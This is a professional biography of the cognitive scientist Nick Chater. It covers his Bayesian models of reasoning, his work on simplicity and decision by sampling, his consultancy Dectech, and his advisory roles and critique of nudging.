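# Nick Chater: A Professional Biography

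## Cambridge, Edinburgh and the first lectureships, to 1996

Nick Chater (born 1965) is a British cognitive scientist and Professor of Behavioural Science at Warwick Business School. He works on reasoning, decision-making, perception and language. In its David E. Rumelhart Prize citation, the Cognitive Science Society credits him with more than three decades of searching for principles that apply across these areas. He has co-founded a research consultancy and advised the British government.

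Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, computer science and neuroscience. Most cognitive scientists assume that thinking is some kind of computation, but they disagree about which kind. On the classical view, the mind works rather like a computer program or a logical proof, applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Connectionism, which revived in the 1980s, models mental processes with artificial neural networks that learn from examples. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between many simple units until the network gives roughly the right outputs, without anyone writing rules into it.

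The Bayesian approach treats beliefs as probabilities and uses the rules of probability to revise them as evidence arrives. The central rule is Bayes' theorem, P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), where H is a hypothesis and D is a piece of data. Put loosely, evidence should raise your confidence in a hypothesis if that evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Chater's early research draws on both traditions, using neural networks and word statistics to study language and Bayesian models to study reasoning.

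### Training

Chater took a first-class degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1986 and a PhD at Edinburgh in 1989, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2006). He wrote the PhD at the university's Centre for Cognitive Science, where research combined psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computing. Funding was mixed too, with the Economic and Social Research Council paying for Chater's studentship and the Science and Engineering Research Council paying for that of his fellow student Mike Oaksford. The Centre's members met in workshops, including one on the mental lexicon (the mind's store of words) and one on "PDP", or parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism. Chater's three supervisors were Terry Myers, the semanticist Robin Cooper and David Willshaw, who worked on neural networks.

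Oaksford later told Warwick Business School that Chater began three separate theses and nearly finished each before he chose the one he submitted.

That one was *Information and Information Processing* (1989), which starts from the odd fact that psychologists had talked about "information processing" since the 1960s but had largely dropped the mathematical theory of information over the same period. That theory, founded by Claude Shannon, measures how much information an event carries by how many possibilities it rules out. A die throw carries more information than a coin toss because it cuts six possibilities to one, rather than two to one. But the theory doesn't cover what the information is about, which is what psychologists studying mental representation mostly want to know.

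The philosopher Fred Dretske had tried in 1981 to close the gap by deriving a theory of content from Shannon's ideas. Chater argued that the derivation was much weaker than Dretske supposed. His main objection was that nobody can say what information a signal carries until they have chosen an "idealisation", a list of the states that count as possible and their probabilities. A throw of a die, for example, carries about 2.6 bits if all six faces count as separate outcomes, but one bit if only odd and even count. Dretske had treated informational properties as absolute, and Chater thought this undermined his applications to psychology. For instance, Dretske used information to separate perception from cognition, and Chater argued that one could move that boundary almost at will by changing the idealisation.

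Chater proposed a revised version of Dretske's account, set out in propositional logic, in which processing information means turning it from a form a system cannot use into one it can. He concluded that Shannon's measures had little part to play in a theory of meaning, but five years later he and Oaksford put them at the centre of a model of reasoning.

### The first posts

After a fellowship with the Research Initiative in Pattern Recognition in the summer of 1989, Chater was a lecturer in psychology at University College London for a year. He then lectured in psychology at Edinburgh from 1990 to 1994 and in experimental psychology at Oxford from 1994 to 1996, before leaving for a chair at Warwick.

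Much of his funded work in these years was connectionist. He held a £57,000 grant with Richard Shillcock and Joe Levy from 1992 to 1994 to model how listeners recognise words in continuous speech. Related papers dealt with how listeners find the boundaries between words, given that speakers do not reliably pause between them. Chater's *Online Publications* lists a 1994 article on connectionist language learning with Morten Christiansen, later his main collaborator on language. His reasoning research received much less funding. The British Academy gave him £3,000 in 1994 for a Bayesian account of the selection task and £4,000 in 1995 for a project called "Are people rational?"

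### Reasoning with Mike Oaksford

Chater and Oaksford met as doctoral students at the Centre, where Cooper supervised them both. Early on, they often worked at Oaksford's flat in Barnton, on the edge of Edinburgh. Their first well-known joint paper, "Against logicist cognitive science" (1991), attacked the idea that everyday thinking consists of logical proof. Ordinary conclusions are provisional. If you are told that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, but you withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In standard logic, extra premises never cancel a valid conclusion. Logicians had built systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but Oaksford and Chater argued that these either gave the wrong answers or required far more computation than a brain could manage.

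If logic is the wrong standard, people who depart from it may not be reasoning badly. The selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966, was the obvious way to test this idea. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

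Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so the logically correct choice is to turn the A and the 7. In the classic results, 4% of people chose that pair, 46% chose the A and the 2, and 33% chose the A alone. Many psychologists and philosophers took this as evidence that people are irrational.

Oaksford, in his thesis *Cognition and Inquiry* (1988), had already objected to the standard behind that verdict, which came from Karl Popper's view that scientists should only try to falsify their theories. By then, philosophers of science had regarded this view as a poor description of science for almost thirty years. Oaksford explained people's choices by the information they stood to gain, but only qualitatively. He and Chater published a quantitative version in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994). Oaksford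 had worked on it at Bangor and Chater at Edinburgh, but by the time it appeared Oaksford had moved to Warwick and Chater to Oxford.

Oaksford and Chater took the method of "rational analysis" from the psychologist John Anderson. The researcher works out the best solution to a task, given people's surroundings, and then checks whether people behave as though they had found it. Oaksford and Chater treated each card in the Wason selection task as a small experiment and asked how much a person should expect to learn from turning it.

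The model compares the hypothesis that the rule holds, so that every p comes with a q, with the hypothesis that p and q are unrelated. The proportion of cards with p is the same under both hypotheses. So is the proportion of q among cards without p, because the rule doesn't apply to them. The model measures uncertainty between the hypotheses with Shannon's formula, −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H), which equals one bit when they are equally likely. Turning a card changes the probabilities according to Bayes' theorem and usually lowers the uncertainty. Because the hidden face is unknown beforehand, the model averages the reduction over the two possible faces, weighted by their probabilities.

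Suppose that one card in ten has p, that one in ten of the remaining cards has q, and that the rule is as likely to be true as false. If the rule holds, the back of the p card must show q; if p and q are unrelated, it shows q with probability 0.1. The overall chance of finding q is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. Finding q raises the probability of the rule to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Finding not-q, which has a probability of 0.45, refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 bits. The same steps give the expected gains for the other three cards. The last column of the table shows how often people turned each card in the studies that Oaksford and Chater pooled.

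| Card | Hidden face | Its probability if the rule holds | Its probability if p and q are unrelated | Expected gain (bits) | People turning the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 89% |
| q | p | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 62% |
| not-q | p | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 25% |
| not-p | q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 16% |

Logic recommends turning the not-q card, but the model ranks it third because it can refute the rule but seldom will. Oaksford and Chater gave the example of testing whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could question people who feel well, hoping to find one who has eaten tripe. Since hardly anyone eats tripe, nearly all of them will say no whether or not the hypothesis is true, and you will learn very little. You would expect to learn more by questioning someone who feels sick, provided that sickness is rare too.

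The result depends on this "rarity assumption", that p and q both describe uncommon things. If p is common, the not-q card becomes more informative than the q card. The starting odds matter much less, because changing them mostly rescales the gains without reordering the cards. Averaged over all the values for which the q card is more informative than the not-q card, the gains were 0.76 bits for p, 0.20 for q, 0.09 for not-q and 0 for not-p. People's choices followed the same order in pooled data from 34 versions of the task and 845 participants.

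Rules with "not" in them were a harder test. For a rule such as "if there is an A, there is not a 2", people tend to turn the 2, which psychologists had attributed to a habit of picking whatever is named in the rule. Oaksford and Chater argued instead that "not a 2" covers many more things than "a 2", so the second half of the rule no longer describes anything rare, and the card that could refute the rule becomes worth turning. Over four kinds of rule with four cards each, the model's values correlated with people's choices at 0.92. This fit depended partly on a constant of 0.1, which they added to every card's value because some people turn the not-p card even though it gives no information.

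They wrote that a good fit shows the model describes behaviour well, but that the behaviour is rational only if the model also describes people's surroundings correctly. The case for human rationality therefore depends on rarity being a fact about the world, or at least about the things people usually make rules about. Someone could accept every equation and still object that a participant looking at four printed cards is not justified in assuming rarity.

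Karl Christoph Klauer raised another problem in 1999, arguing that information gain is the wrong thing to maximise. In decision theory, evidence is valuable to the extent that it improves someone's decision, so the consequences of a wrong verdict matter as well as the uncertainty. Klauer thought a decision-theoretic analysis was better justified and might also fit the data better. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Information gain and decision-theoretic approaches to data selection* (1999) that the two approaches were equally well justified, and appealed to existing experiments for the cases where the predictions differ. Their reply on justification seems fair, because the standard task attaches no penalty to a wrong answer, and a person who just wants to know whether the rule is true has reason to care about uncertainty for its own sake.

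Jonathan Evans and David Over had earlier called the 1994 account normatively incorrect and pointed to two sets of results that it could not model. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater answered the first criticism with an equivalent measure and modified the model in response to the second. They made no such changes in response to Donald Laming, who held that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic.

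Another limitation is that the model ranks single cards, whereas participants choose one of 16 possible combinations of the four cards. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) observed that no existing account explained the frequencies of all 16, though they counted a 2005 paper co-written by Oaksford as a step in that direction.

Chater and Oaksford also organised a conference on rational models of cognition at Warwick in 1996 and wrote *Rationality in an Uncertain World* (1998). In 1999 they published a probabilistic model of syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments about "all", "some" and "none". They also worked on conditional inference, the conclusions that people draw from "if … then" statements. In *Bayesian Rationality* (2007), they combined this work and argued that human reasoning is uncertain inference and should be judged by probability theory, not logic. After Chater received the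 Rumelhart Prize, Oaksford, by then retired, co-edited a journal issue in his honour and said they had collaborated for almost 40 years.

### Learning word classes from their company

In the early 1990s Chater also worked with Steven Finch, and later with Martin Redington, on how children learn which words are nouns, which are verbs and so on. The problem looks circular, because grammatical rules apply to classes of words. A child needs the classes to use the rules, but it is hard to see how to identify the classes without the rules. One possible clue is which other words tend to appear near a word. "Truck" and "house" both tend to follow "the", while "going" and "eating" do not.

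The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had trained a neural network to predict the next word in sentences from a tiny artificial language, and found that it came to treat words of the same class alike. Chater and P. Conkey showed in 1992 that simply counting which words follow which gives almost the same grouping. Counting is also far more practical for real language, because it needs only one pass through the text, whereas Elman's network had needed 50 passes through 2,700 items. Finch and Chater applied the counting method to large collections of written English and got clusters that matched the standard word classes well, as Redington, Chater and Finch described in *Distributional Information and the Acquisition of Linguistic Categories* (1993).

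Infants, however, hear speech rather than written English. For the fullest version of the work, *Distributional Information* (1998), Redington, Chater and Finch therefore used transcripts from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with and around children. They kept only the adults' speech, including false starts and made-up words, which came to more than 2.5 million words from over 3,000 speakers.

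For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, the program first counts how often each of the 150 most frequent words appears in each of the two positions before it and the two after it, which gives every word a profile of 600 numbers. It then compares each pair of profiles by rank correlation, so that a few very large counts, such as the one for "of the", do not dominate the result. Finally, it merges the most similar words into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity gives separate groups.

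At the level they chose, 12 large clusters held 910 of the 1,000 words, and most were easy to recognise, including one of 317 nouns, several of verbs and another of adjectives. The researchers scored the result by looking at pairs of words. Of the pairs that the program grouped together, between 72% and 79% belonged to the same class according to a standard database (the paper gives slightly different figures in two places), against 27% for random groups of the same sizes. Of all the pairs that belonged to the same class, the program grouped together a little under half, against about 16% by chance. Accuracy was highest for nouns, at 90%, and was 72% for verbs, but it was poor for adverbs and most of the small grammatical words. Redington and colleagues attributed the difference to the words' surroundings, which are predictable for nouns and verbs because they sit next to a handful of very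 common words such as "the" and "to", while "the" itself can sit next to almost anything.

The work bore on a long-running debate about how much of language is innate. Steven Pinker had argued in 1984 that learning from distributions could not work, because a child would face an unmanageable number of possible patterns and would infer false ones. A child who heard "John eats meat", "John eats slowly" and "the meat is good" might conclude that "the slowly is good" is also English. Redington and colleagues replied that a learner need not search every pattern, since the immediately neighbouring words carry most of the useful information, and that no sensible method draws conclusions from single sentences. Children also seemed to hear enough speech. The method began to work well at about a million words, and an hour of play a day with a talkative mother would supply about 1.5 million in a year.

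These results measure what can be learned from the speech, not what children do with it. The researchers picked the cutting level by hand and gave each word only its most common class, so a word used as both noun and verb counted as one or the other. They presented distribution as one source of evidence alongside meaning, sound and whatever knowledge is innate. In *The universality of simple distributional methods*, Redington, Chater and colleagues applied the approach to Mandarin Chinese.

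## Professor at Warwick and University College London, 1996 to 2010

Chater became Professor of Psychology at Warwick in 1996, seven years after finishing his PhD. His curriculum vitae lists the British Psychological Society's Cognitive Psychology Award for 1995, which he shared with Oaksford, and the same society's Spearman Medal for 1996. Some accounts mistakenly merge these two honours into a joint medal dated 1995. The society began awarding the Spearman Medal in 1965 and has since retired it. The society's archivist, Claire Jackson, explains that the medal went to early-career researchers for outstanding published work.

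In 1997 Chater won the Experimental Psychology Society's annual prize. He gave the prize lecture, "The rational analysis of cognition", at Oxford that March. The society's *EPS Prize Lectures* page lists it as the fourth in the series. Rational analysis was the method behind his model of the selection task, but by then he was also looking for ideas that would apply to more of the mind than reasoning, including two he worked on in these years, simplicity and comparison.

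### The simplicity principle

Any information that reaches the senses fits infinitely many interpretations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and infinitely many grammars allow any handful of sentences. Yet people settle on one interpretation, usually without noticing the others.

Psychologists had two main explanations of how vision manages this. Under the likelihood principle, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, people see whatever is most probably there. Under the simplicity principle, which the Gestalt psychologists favoured, they see whatever gives the simplest description of the image. Supporters of the two principles had argued for about a century. In *Reconciling simplicity and likelihood principles in perceptual organization* (1996), Chater argued that they were two versions of the same principle.

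The link comes from Shannon's information theory, in which the ideal code for an item of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits long. Common items get shorter codes than rare ones, as in Morse code, which uses a single dot for E. To describe an image D, you can first name an interpretation H and then add whatever H leaves open. The total length is log₂(1/P(H)) + log₂(1/P(D|H)), which equals −log₂[P(H) × P(D|H)]. By Bayes' theorem, P(H) × P(D|H) is proportional to P(H|D), the probability of the interpretation given the image. The interpretation that gives the shortest total description is therefore the most probable.

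A small ellipse on the retina could come from a small ellipse facing the viewer or from a larger one at a steep angle. If each object has a probability of 1/16, naming either takes four bits. Suppose the facing ellipse produces this image from one viewing angle in four, which adds two bits, and the slanted one from only one in 32, which adds five. The totals are then six and nine bits. The three-bit difference makes the facing ellipse 2³, or eight, times as probable, so both principles favour it. If the slanted object were eight times as common as the other, naming it would take three fewer bits and the two interpretations would tie.

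Thornton (2014) wrote in *Infotropism as the underlying principle of perceptual organization* that the equivalence of the two principles was "now widely assumed". But *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) had criticized the equivalence for mixing up two kinds of probability. Subjective probabilities can simply restate the lengths of the codes a person uses, so a six-bit description gets a probability of 1/64 whatever the world is like. The likelihood principle needs objective probabilities, meaning how often things really occur. This objection seems right, but it narrows Chater's result more than it refutes it. The algebra works for either kind of probability, but it doesn't show that simple interpretations are usually true, which also requires the mind's codes to match the world's frequencies.

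Shannon's formula has another drawback: it requires probabilities. Chater and the mathematician Paul Vitányi therefore turned to Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that applies to a single object. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a string of "01" repeated a million times, but a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, however long x is.

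In *Simplicity* (2003), Chater and Vitányi proposed that much of perception, learning and thought consists of compressing data in this sense, an idea they credited to the physicist Ernst Mach. They had to show that choosing the simplest pattern is a good way to learn and that people do it. They cited two mathematical results for the first point. The first is that, under quite general conditions, the shortest code for data is the most probable explanation of it, given a particular set of starting probabilities called the universal prior. The second is that predictions based on the shortest code are very likely to become largely correct.

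The evidence about people came from many areas. The length of the shortest code for a concept such as "A and (B or C)" closely predicts how fast people learn it. People pick out simple patterns from noise more easily, and they remember a stimulus better when they can find more structure in it. Ulrike Hahn, Chater and a colleague measured the similarity of two things by how simple a distortion it takes to turn one into the other. Their experiments confirmed predictions that earlier theories of similarity did not make. Chater and Emmanuel Pothos also built a model in which people sort objects into the groups that give the shortest description.

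The brain seems to compress visual input at early stages, but Chater and Vitányi acknowledged that it also uses highly redundant codes, which seems to count against the principle. They named two obstacles to testing the principle directly. First, its predictions depend on how the mind represents a stimulus, which psychologists dispute. The choice of programming language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a very long string but can matter a great deal for the small figures and short sequences in a psychology experiment. Second, people may prefer the simplest interpretation they can find and still miss a simpler one.

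The simplicity principle is hard to refute because a supporter can blame any failed prediction on a wrong guess about the code or on an incomplete search. Specific models, such as the one for sorting objects, are easier to test because each one uses a definite code. Chater and Vitányi recommended simplicity only as a "potentially important" unifying principle.

### Decision by sampling

The idea about comparison started from perception, where people are good at telling which of two stimuli is larger but bad at estimating the size of either one alone. Chater, Neil Stewart and the psychologist Gordon D. A. Brown developed a model of this in 2005 and extended it to money and risk in "Decision by sampling" (2006). According to Warwick Business School, Stewart is a former PhD student of Chater's.

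The leading account of risky choice was prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1979. They had found choices that economists' standard model, expected utility theory, could not explain. When people chose between an 80% chance of £4,000 and a certain £3,000, 80% took the certain money. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each sum by its probability, so dividing both probabilities by the same number should never reverse anyone's preference.

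Prospect theory deals with this with curves that convert real amounts and probabilities into subjective ones. The curve for money flattens as gains or losses grow, and is steeper for losses than for gains. The curve for probability is steepest near 0 and 1, so the step from 80% to certainty counts for more than the step from 20% to 25%. Kahneman and Tversky chose these shapes because they describe people's choices well. Stewart, Chater and Brown wanted to explain where the shapes come from.

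In their theory, people judge an amount by drawing a few comparison values from memory or their surroundings and counting how many of them it exceeds, without having any such curve in their heads. Stewart (2009), in *Decision by sampling*, gave the example of a gain of £12. Compared with £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82, it exceeds two of the five sums, so its subjective value is 0.4. Compared with £2, £4, £7, £9 and £20, it exceeds four, so its value is 0.8. The comparison depends only on which sum is larger, not on the size of the difference.

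If people draw their comparison values from experience, the curves should reflect the amounts they encounter. The researchers approximated these amounts with about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large British bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones. An increase from £10 to £20 therefore moves past many remembered sums, while an increase from £1,010 to £1,020 moves past hardly any, so the curve for gains flattens.

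Stewart estimated that subjective value rises roughly as the amount to the power of 0.47, compared with 0.43 to 0.54 in earlier experiments. With that exponent, a gain has to be more than four times as large to feel twice as good. Payments out of the accounts gave a similar curve for losses, but it started more steeply than the curve for gains because there were more small debits than small credits. This difference reproduces loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it.

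For probabilities, the researchers counted how often phrases such as "never", "possible" and "always" appear in a large collection of British English. The extreme phrases were much more common than the middling ones, so the curve was steepest at both ends, again as in prospect theory.

In 2008 Stewart and a colleague, Simpson, added a procedure for predicting a choice between two gambles, which these curves cannot do alone. The person picks an amount or a probability from one of the gambles at random and compares it with another value, which is equally likely to come from the current choice or from memory. A favourable comparison earns the gamble a point, and the person stops when one gamble is far enough ahead. Amounts and probabilities both earn points, but the procedure never multiplies one by the other, unlike expected utility theory and prospect theory.

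With no parameters adjusted to fit the data, the procedure predicted the majority preference in all 16 of the Kahneman and Tversky choices they tested. It accounted for 87% of the variation in how many people chose each option. Stewart supplied a reason why this support is weaker than it sounds. Statisticians have long known that adding up pros and cons with equal weights predicts nearly as well as weighting each one carefully. The procedure is close to an equal-weight version of prospect theory, so it would probably have fitted these choices fairly well even if people do not sample and count.

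Experiments that change the comparison values are a stronger test, because theories with fixed curves predict that the change will have no effect. Stewart, Chater, Henry Stott and Stian Reimers had published such experiments in 2003. One group chose among five gambles ranging from a 50% chance of £50 to a 70% chance of £30. Another group chose among five safer gambles, ranging from a 75% chance of £25 to a 95% chance of £5. Each safer gamble had a chance 25 percentage points higher and a prize £25 lower than its riskier counterpart, so both held the same rank within their sets.

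The two groups spread their choices in much the same way, as the ranking account predicts. Expected utility theory implies that anyone cautious enough to choose one of the safest gambles in the second set should have chosen the safest gamble in the first. People spread their choices across the second set even though the average payoff fell from £18.75 for the riskiest gamble to £4.75 for the safest. But these results had helped to inspire decision by sampling, so they were not predicted in advance.

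The theory has trouble with large sums. When Stewart extended the curve for gains to the full range of bank payments, the exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.11, and all sums above about £10,000 had practically the same value. Taken literally, this would make people almost indifferent between £20,000 and £200,000. Stewart blamed the bank data and the assumption that people sample from it at random, since someone buying a house will think of other house prices rather than the price of a cup of coffee. This is a sensible reply, but the theory then also needs to explain which memories come to mind. Otherwise, a researcher could explain many different valuations after the event by choosing a suitable sample.

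### Applied research and the move to London

Chater's funding grew a great deal at Warwick, and more of it went to practical problems. The largest grant on his curriculum vitae, £950,000 for 2000 to 2003, was to build and equip laboratories for an Institute for Applied Cognitive Science. It came from the Joint Infrastructure Fund, through the Economic and Social Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. He also shared a £470,000 Leverhulme Trust grant with Jonathan Solity and Gordon Brown to apply cognitive science to classroom teaching, and another of £260,000 to study online financial advice. The Institute of Actuaries paid £20,000 for research on consumer decisions, and HSBC funded a fellowship on the same subject.

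On 1 October 2005 Chater moved to University College London as Professor of Cognitive and Decision Sciences. In 2006 he began a three-year Leverhulme fellowship on fundamental principles of cognition. He and Oaksford also held a conference in London that year called "The probabilistic mind", and he edited a journal issue on probabilistic models of cognition with Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille. While at University College London he finished *Bayesian Rationality* with Oaksford and, in 2008, published a paper with Christiansen on the evolution of language.

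### Decision Technology

In 2002 Chater and Henry Stott, his co-author on the gambling experiments, founded Decision Technology, or Dectech, to apply behavioural psychology to commercial problems. Stott was a former director of the management consultancy Oliver Wyman, which Chater had advised in 2001 on consumer research for a report on British savings. Dectech, which is unrelated to the price-comparison firm Decision Technologies, began as a Warwick spin-out with Chater as research director. According to Dectech's *Who we are*, the company left the university for central London in 2005, the year Chater also moved there.

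The firm's main method, Behaviourlab, is a randomised trial in a replica of the setting where people would normally make the choice. To compare two ways of describing an investment's risks, for example, researchers would randomly assign participants to see one version or the other, then compare what the two groups chose. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the wording. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on people's own explanations of their choices. However, participants may take less care over a simulated purchase than over a real one.

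Dectech says its first Behaviourlab project was a 2004 study for the energy supplier E.ON of how familiarity with a brand affects sales. In 2008 it worked with the Association of British Insurers, using the method to improve how investment risks are disclosed. The firm also says that in 2009 it ran the European Commission's first behavioural study, on how different options for regulation would affect investment advice. In 2015 it tested simpler energy pricing with EDF Energy and the consumer group Which?. Dectech's account gives the clients and the questions but no findings, so it is evidence of demand for the method but not of how well the method predicts what customers do.

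Dectech launched Behaviourlab as a named methodology in 2020, sixteen years after first using it. Chater has stayed with the company throughout. Companies House's *Decision Technology Limited* page records that he and Stott became directors on 1 July 2002. After another director resigned in October 2023, both remained on the board with Richard Lewis, who joined in 2009.

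## Warwick Business School, government advice and the turn against nudging, since 2010

Chater left University College London in 2010 for Warwick Business School, where he became Professor of Behavioural Science and founded the Behavioural Science Group. Its researchers use experiments to study people's beliefs, values and choices, and how these affect personal relationships, organisations and markets. In *Behaviour in Business and Society*, the University of Warwick describes the group as the largest of its kind in Europe, but gives no supporting figures.

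By 2012 Chater was also an associate dean. According to Warwick Business School, he teaches Behavioural Sciences for the Manager on the MBA, and Decision Making and Judgement on several master's programmes. He and colleagues at the school developed virtual bargaining, a theory of how people coordinate.

He also co-created *The Human Zoo*, a BBC Radio 4 programme on the psychology of everyday life and politics, and was its resident scientist for eight series between 2013 and 2016. The university puts the audience at 1.5 million and says that more than 6,000 people completed the experiments on an accompanying website.

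### Advising the Nudge Unit

A nudge steers people's choices by changing how the options are presented, without banning anything or adding significant financial incentives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). In *Nudging and Its Discontents* (2026), Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as enrolling children in free school lunches automatically. Automatic enrolment works largely because many people stick with the default out of inertia.

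Nudging appealed partly because it cost little. Harford (2026) recalled in *Nudge or tax?* that David Cameron, shortly before becoming prime minister, opened a talk by asking how to "make things better without spending more money". One of Cameron's answers was to show people how their energy use compared with their neighbours'.

The Behavioural Insights Team began work inside Downing Street in 2010. According to the team's *Richard Thaler* page, Thaler helped to set it up and his book gave it the nickname "Nudge Unit". Its staff use behavioural research to redesign public services and test the changes in trials before they go into wide use. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge names Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, as chair of the team's academic advisory panel. The panel's other members included Thaler and senior academics from British universities.

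Chater was on the panel by December 2013. The Behavioural Insights Team has also listed him as an academic affiliate, along with Sunstein, Thaler and the health psychologist Theresa Marteau. In *Professor Nick Chater*, Warwick Business School now refers to his advisory role in the past tense.

He was already speaking to officials in June 2012, at a government roundtable that the team co-sponsored. He told them that supermarkets compete on price and quality, but that a tidy shop or a wide range of products can do more to persuade customers they are getting value for money. He suggested that people may judge crime in a similar way, going by how an area looks because they seldom see crime happen. The UK Government's *New Perspectives from the Behavioural Sciences for Government Policy Making* (2012) records his advice that small changes at critical points could significantly affect outcomes.

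### The Climate Change Committee

In 2016 Chater joined the Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK and devolved governments on reducing emissions. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires it to advise on long-term targets and on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods. It must also report on progress towards them, assess the risks climate change poses to the UK and report on how well the country is adapting.

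Chater and the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré joined the Committee on Climate Change through an open competition. In the committee's announcement, *Professor Corinne Le Quéré and Professor Nick Chater join the Committee*, Chater said that "really dramatic reductions in carbon emissions" would require profound changes in how people use energy, food and industrial products, and in how industry produces them. The committee included a behavioural scientist because of this need to change what people do. The UK Government has also listed behaviour change as a desired area of expertise when advertising for members.

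Chater's main documented contribution was the briefing "Net Zero after Covid: Behavioural Principles for Building Back Better". It informed the Climate Change Committee's advice on the Sixth Carbon Budget, which the government put into law in 2021. His term ended in July 2022. The committee's *Lord Deben to continue in post until mid-2023* (2022) gives its length as more than six years.

### The i-frame and the s-frame

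George Loewenstein, a behavioural economist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the Nudge Unit's advisory board. He and Chater first met at a day-long retreat in Westminster in December 2013. Loewenstein told Bittel, in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, that over lunch and later in a pub he and Chater found they both admired the unit but had growing doubts about nudging. They thought that nudges had little effect and that companies were promoting them as a substitute for policies that might hurt profits.

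Chater's views changed slowly. He and Loewenstein raised some of their concerns in a 2017 paper, but Chater continued to advise on individual behaviour. They set out the full argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, a working paper released in March 2022. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2023 with commentaries from other researchers and a reply, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* In the reply, Chater and Loewenstein wrote that they had spent about two decades trying to help people lose weight, save more and live more sustainably. Some of their interventions had failed, and others had worked but made little difference to the size of the problem.

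An i-frame policy ("i" for individual) tries to help individuals do better under society's existing rules, while an s-frame policy ("s" for system) changes those rules.

| Problem | i-frame policy | s-frame policy |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Showing households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' | Taxing carbon |
| Obesity | Putting calorie counts on labels | Taxing sugar |
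| Retirement income | Enrolling workers in savings plans unless they opt out | Expanding state pensions |
| Plastic waste | Painting footprints that lead to bins | Banning plastic bags |

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) wrote that nudging had rested on the hope that "small changes can make a big difference". Chater had told officials much the same in 2012. Their main evidence against that hope came from Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who analysed all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials published in academic journals.

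DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, in which journals mostly print studies that find large effects. They also asked academics and practitioners to predict the results, and the practitioners' forecasts were more realistic. An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having if the nudge is only a reworded letter. But it's far too small to replace a tax or a regulation, which is the comparison that matters to Chater and Loewenstein.

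Even a very effective nudge may do little about the underlying problem. When Swiss energy customers received a more expensive green tariff by default, over 85% of individuals and 75% of businesses kept it for years. But electricity companies mostly supplied them with green power that already existed, which left less for everyone else, and did not immediately generate more. If enough people joined, higher prices might encourage investment, but they would also drive customers away.

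Behavioural scientists often blame low retirement saving on present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones. Chater and Loewenstein replied that people were surely just as impatient a generation ago, when retirement was easier to afford. Until the 1980s, most American companies promised their staff a predictable pension, usually tied to final salary. Companies then moved to plans in which workers build up their own savings and bear the risk of bad investments or of outliving their money. In 2019, 48% of Americans aged 55 to 64 had no 401(k), the main type of workplace savings plan. Those who had one held a median balance of $144,000, which comes to $600 a month over 20 years before any investment returns.

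The number of people saving for retirement rose substantially at firms that adopted automatic enrolment, but many of them would have joined eventually anyway. Others withdrew their savings when they changed jobs, and workers whose employers offered no plan gained nothing. Low default contributions can even reduce saving, because some people who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the default. Research by Chater's consultancy, Decision Technology, found that many people in Britain wrongly believe that enrolment has taken care of their retirement. The economist David Laibson, once a leading advocate of these methods, concluded in 2020 that they had made little difference to American retirement saving.

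Not long ago, Australia had lower retirement savings than the United States. It then made saving universal, required substantial contributions from employers and workers, and banned almost all early withdrawals. It is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. This is good evidence that compulsory saving can work, although comparing two countries cannot isolate the effect of each rule as a randomised trial could. Chater and Loewenstein accept that governments can rarely test system-wide policies in randomised trials, and they worry that treating such trials as the gold standard therefore steers researchers towards nudges.

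Their most disputed claim is that nudges reduce support for stronger policies, an effect they call "crowding out". In a 2019 study, Loewenstein and two colleagues found that people were less supportive of a carbon tax after learning about a possible green-energy nudge. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. In a randomised experiment in Japan, households assigned to report their energy-saving actions were also less supportive of a carbon tax. A review of many studies found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for environmental policies.

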